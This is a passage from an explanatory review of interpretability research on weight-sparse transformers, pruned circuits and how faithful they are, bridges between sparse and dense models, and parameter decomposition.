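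These models need no transcoder. The units are the model's own neurons, attention channels and residual channels (the individual numbers in the residual stream), and a connection is a nonzero weight between two of them. Each neuron reads from and writes to only a few residual channels, so for most pairs of neurons, the later one reads none of the channels the earlier one writes to, and the virtual weight between them is exactly zero. For example, if one neuron writes to 4 of 2,048 channels and a later neuron reads from 4, all chosen at random, they have no channel in common more than 99% of the time. In an ordinary model, nearly every pair of an earlier and a later neuron has a nonzero virtual weight.

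Unlike training the masked transcoder, training a sparse language model also discourages harmful connections, because the model is trained to predict text rather than to copy another model. Gao and colleagues still found concepts spread over several units that also had other functions, although less so than in ordinary models.

### Finding the circuit for a task

To measure how understandable the models were, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations. In one, it has to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark, whichever opened it.

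For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest set of units that could still do it. They deleted a unit by fixing its activation at its average over the training data, and they trained a mask to minimise a combination of the task loss and the number of units kept. They usually aimed for a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. The mask is the same for all prompts and token positions, so Gao's announcement of the work describes the circuits as global. However, each circuit is global only within one task, while a virtual weight is the same for any input. The researchers checked some units across the whole training distribution and found that only some of those kept the same meaning.

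The quotation circuit has 12 units and 9 connections. At the opening mark, an early MLP layer computes one signal that is positive for either kind of mark and another that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the quoted text, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second, which raises the score of the matching closing mark. The four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 in the circuit. Gao and colleagues think this is few enough that someone might be able to work out the circuit from the weights without using the task.

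A circuit for counting brackets is less tidy but provides better evidence. It computes how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. If this is right, an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make the model treat a flat list as nested, and a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model treat a nested list as flat. Both predictions were correct for the full model, before any units were deleted. Ordinary models of similar ability also made errors on the long lists.

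This circuit would be much harder to find from the weights alone. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the units left out of the simplified account add another 1,217.

### The trade between ability and circuit size

When Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with an ordinary model that predicted text equally well, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size made the circuits smaller still but made the model worse at predicting text. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same made the circuits smaller and the model better at predicting text.

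Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply full blocks of numbers. One common chip does this about 16 times as fast as other arithmetic, and scattered nonzero weights can't easily use the faster circuits. The researchers had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models understandable, and they don't expect anyone to train the most capable models this way.

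### Connecting a sparse model to an existing one

A masked transcoder may describe its model inaccurately, but researchers can measure its errors against that model. Sparse models are easier to describe exactly, though even a correct description may not apply to any other model. Gao and colleagues found that sparse and ordinary models perform poorly on largely the same tokens. The correlation between their losses was about as high as between two ordinary models trained from different seeds. This makes it more plausible that the sparse and ordinary models use similar circuits, but models can make similar predictions in different ways.

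The researchers therefore tried training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one that was already trained. Before every attention and MLP layer, a "bridge" converts each model's internal vectors into the other's. Training rewards accurate conversion and requires predictions to stay close to the ordinary model's when a run starts in one model and switches to the other partway through.

They tested this by changing one unit in the sparse model and using a bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model. In the first test, the text had an opening double quotation mark, and they set the unit that tracks the type of quotation mark to the value it would have for a single mark. The ordinary model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. In the second test, they changed a unit for whether a line of code should end in a colon, which had a weaker effect in the expected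 direction.

These preliminary results come from two hand-picked units in four-layer models. They show that the sparse model's units correspond to something the ordinary model uses, but not that the connections between those units do. Gao and colleagues suggest that the bridges might eventually help researchers study interference weights in ordinary models.

*Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Draye, Lei et al., 2025) further trains existing models with up to 7 billion parameters until attention uses about 0.4% of its connections. The models predict text as well as before, and circuits for particular tasks have up to 100 times fewer edges. They lose far less ability than models trained from the start with all their weights sparse. However, the further training changes the model, and an unchanged loss doesn't prove that it still computes its predictions in the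 same way.

### Readable circuits that the model doesn't use

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), Drori later repeated the OpenAI experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Drori reports that sparse models usually did have smaller circuits and the circuits looked understandable, but some of them didn't match what the full model was doing.

One test used a nonsense task. After a sentence such as "when rita went to the woods", the pruned circuit had to predict "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. A normal language model wouldn't be expected to do this, but pruning still produced a circuit of about 30 units that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 units. So a small circuit that performs a task isn't good evidence that the model contains a mechanism for it.

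Deleting a unit can create a new mechanism if that unit was offsetting another. Suppose that after a female name, one unit adds 3 to the score of "when" and another subtracts 3. These effects cancel in the full model, but if pruning deletes only the second unit, the remaining circuit raises the score of "when" by 3.

Drori also found that components behaved differently after pruning in the circuits for real tasks. One head attended strongly to the name in the full model but equally to every token in the pruned circuit. The pruned circuit could still do the task because its remaining units carried information only at names. Another unit was active on male names in the full model but on female names in the pruned circuit.

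The clearest failure came from sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person. Drori pruned a model using only sentences in which the two people had different genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The full model can't have relied on the second rule, because it still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 when both people had the same gender. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of those produced circuits that followed the second rule and gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender sentences.

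Normalization explains some of this. A pruned model writes less to the residual stream, so the final normalization divides by a smaller number and magnifies what is left. When Drori fixed the normalization denominators at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger. They generalized better in one model but worse in another.

Drori's criticism applies to the pruning method, not to sparse training. It is also unclear how badly the criticism affects the original circuits, because Drori set deleted units to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average. Drori used zeros because they gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful.

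Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits would fail a stricter test, in which deleted units take values from other text instead of a constant average. They argued that unusual activations should generally harm a circuit's performance, so their method was unlikely to make circuits look better than they were. The nonsense task is a counterexample, at least when deleted units are set to zero. In a comment on the post, someone who appears to be from Gao's team praised the evidence that units behave differently after pruning. The commenter was surprised that setting deleted units to zero gave smaller circuits, since the team had generally found the opposite. The bracket circuit is less open to Drori's objection because the researchers tested its predictions on the full model.

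Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found a similar problem when they pruned a different kind of graph. On "The princess lost her crown", their model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Ordinary pruning left six components, which gave "her" a probability of 0.895. When they also required the prediction to hold no matter which deleted components an adversary restored, they had to keep 150 components. The six-component graph included the main routes but left out most of what the model depends on.

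Researchers can avoid pruning by studying individual weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested explanations of single weights in one of the OpenAI models, in a sparse and an ordinary model from Drori, and in Pythia-70M. A substantial share of the nonzero weights in the sparse models passed, a far larger share than in the ordinary ones. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, which describes closely related work, stresses that these explanations have to hold across all the training text, not only on one task. Such explanations are closer to what researchers want from global weights, although explaining each weight doesn't yet show how the weights work together.

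### Why parameter components still interfere

Parameter decomposition keeps the original model and breaks its weights into simpler parts. An early version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, was too expensive for language models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made it cheaper by testing how the output changes when parts are randomly weakened, and Bushnaq and colleagues added an adversary that looks for the most damaging combinations. They write each weight matrix as a sum of components:

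$$W \approx \sum_c u_c\,v_c^{\top}$$

Each component $c$ reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes another, $u_c$. If $c$ writes to the residual stream and a later component $c'$ reads from it, the virtual weight between them is $u_c \cdot v_{c'}$. This has the same form as the dot product of a decoder vector and an encoder vector.

Bushnaq and colleagues ended up with almost 10,000 active components in a four-layer model whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. Like transcoder features, the components overlap because there are too many for all of them to use orthogonal directions. Only about 205 components matter at an average token, but many others still respond to what is in the stream. Turner and colleagues therefore expect the same kinds of interference.

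The components do have other advantages. When the researchers allowed up to eight times as many components, the number in use hardly changed, whereas transcoders given more features split their features further. The components also helped explain attention. One component helps determine where the model attends from forms of "to be". Its strongest fixed connections were to a component for "it" and another for words such as "there". On real text, these pairs did direct attention from the verb to those words, sometimes to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

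Training also limits how much harm the unused components can do, since the output should stay the same whether they are present or not. The researchers only partly achieved this, as the predictions held up fairly well when the adversary had 20 steps to search for a harmful combination, but not when it had 160. They don't think complete resistance would be desirable either. An adversary can add up small, accidental interactions between unused components until they change the output, so requiring complete resistance could rule out a correct decomposition because its components interfere.
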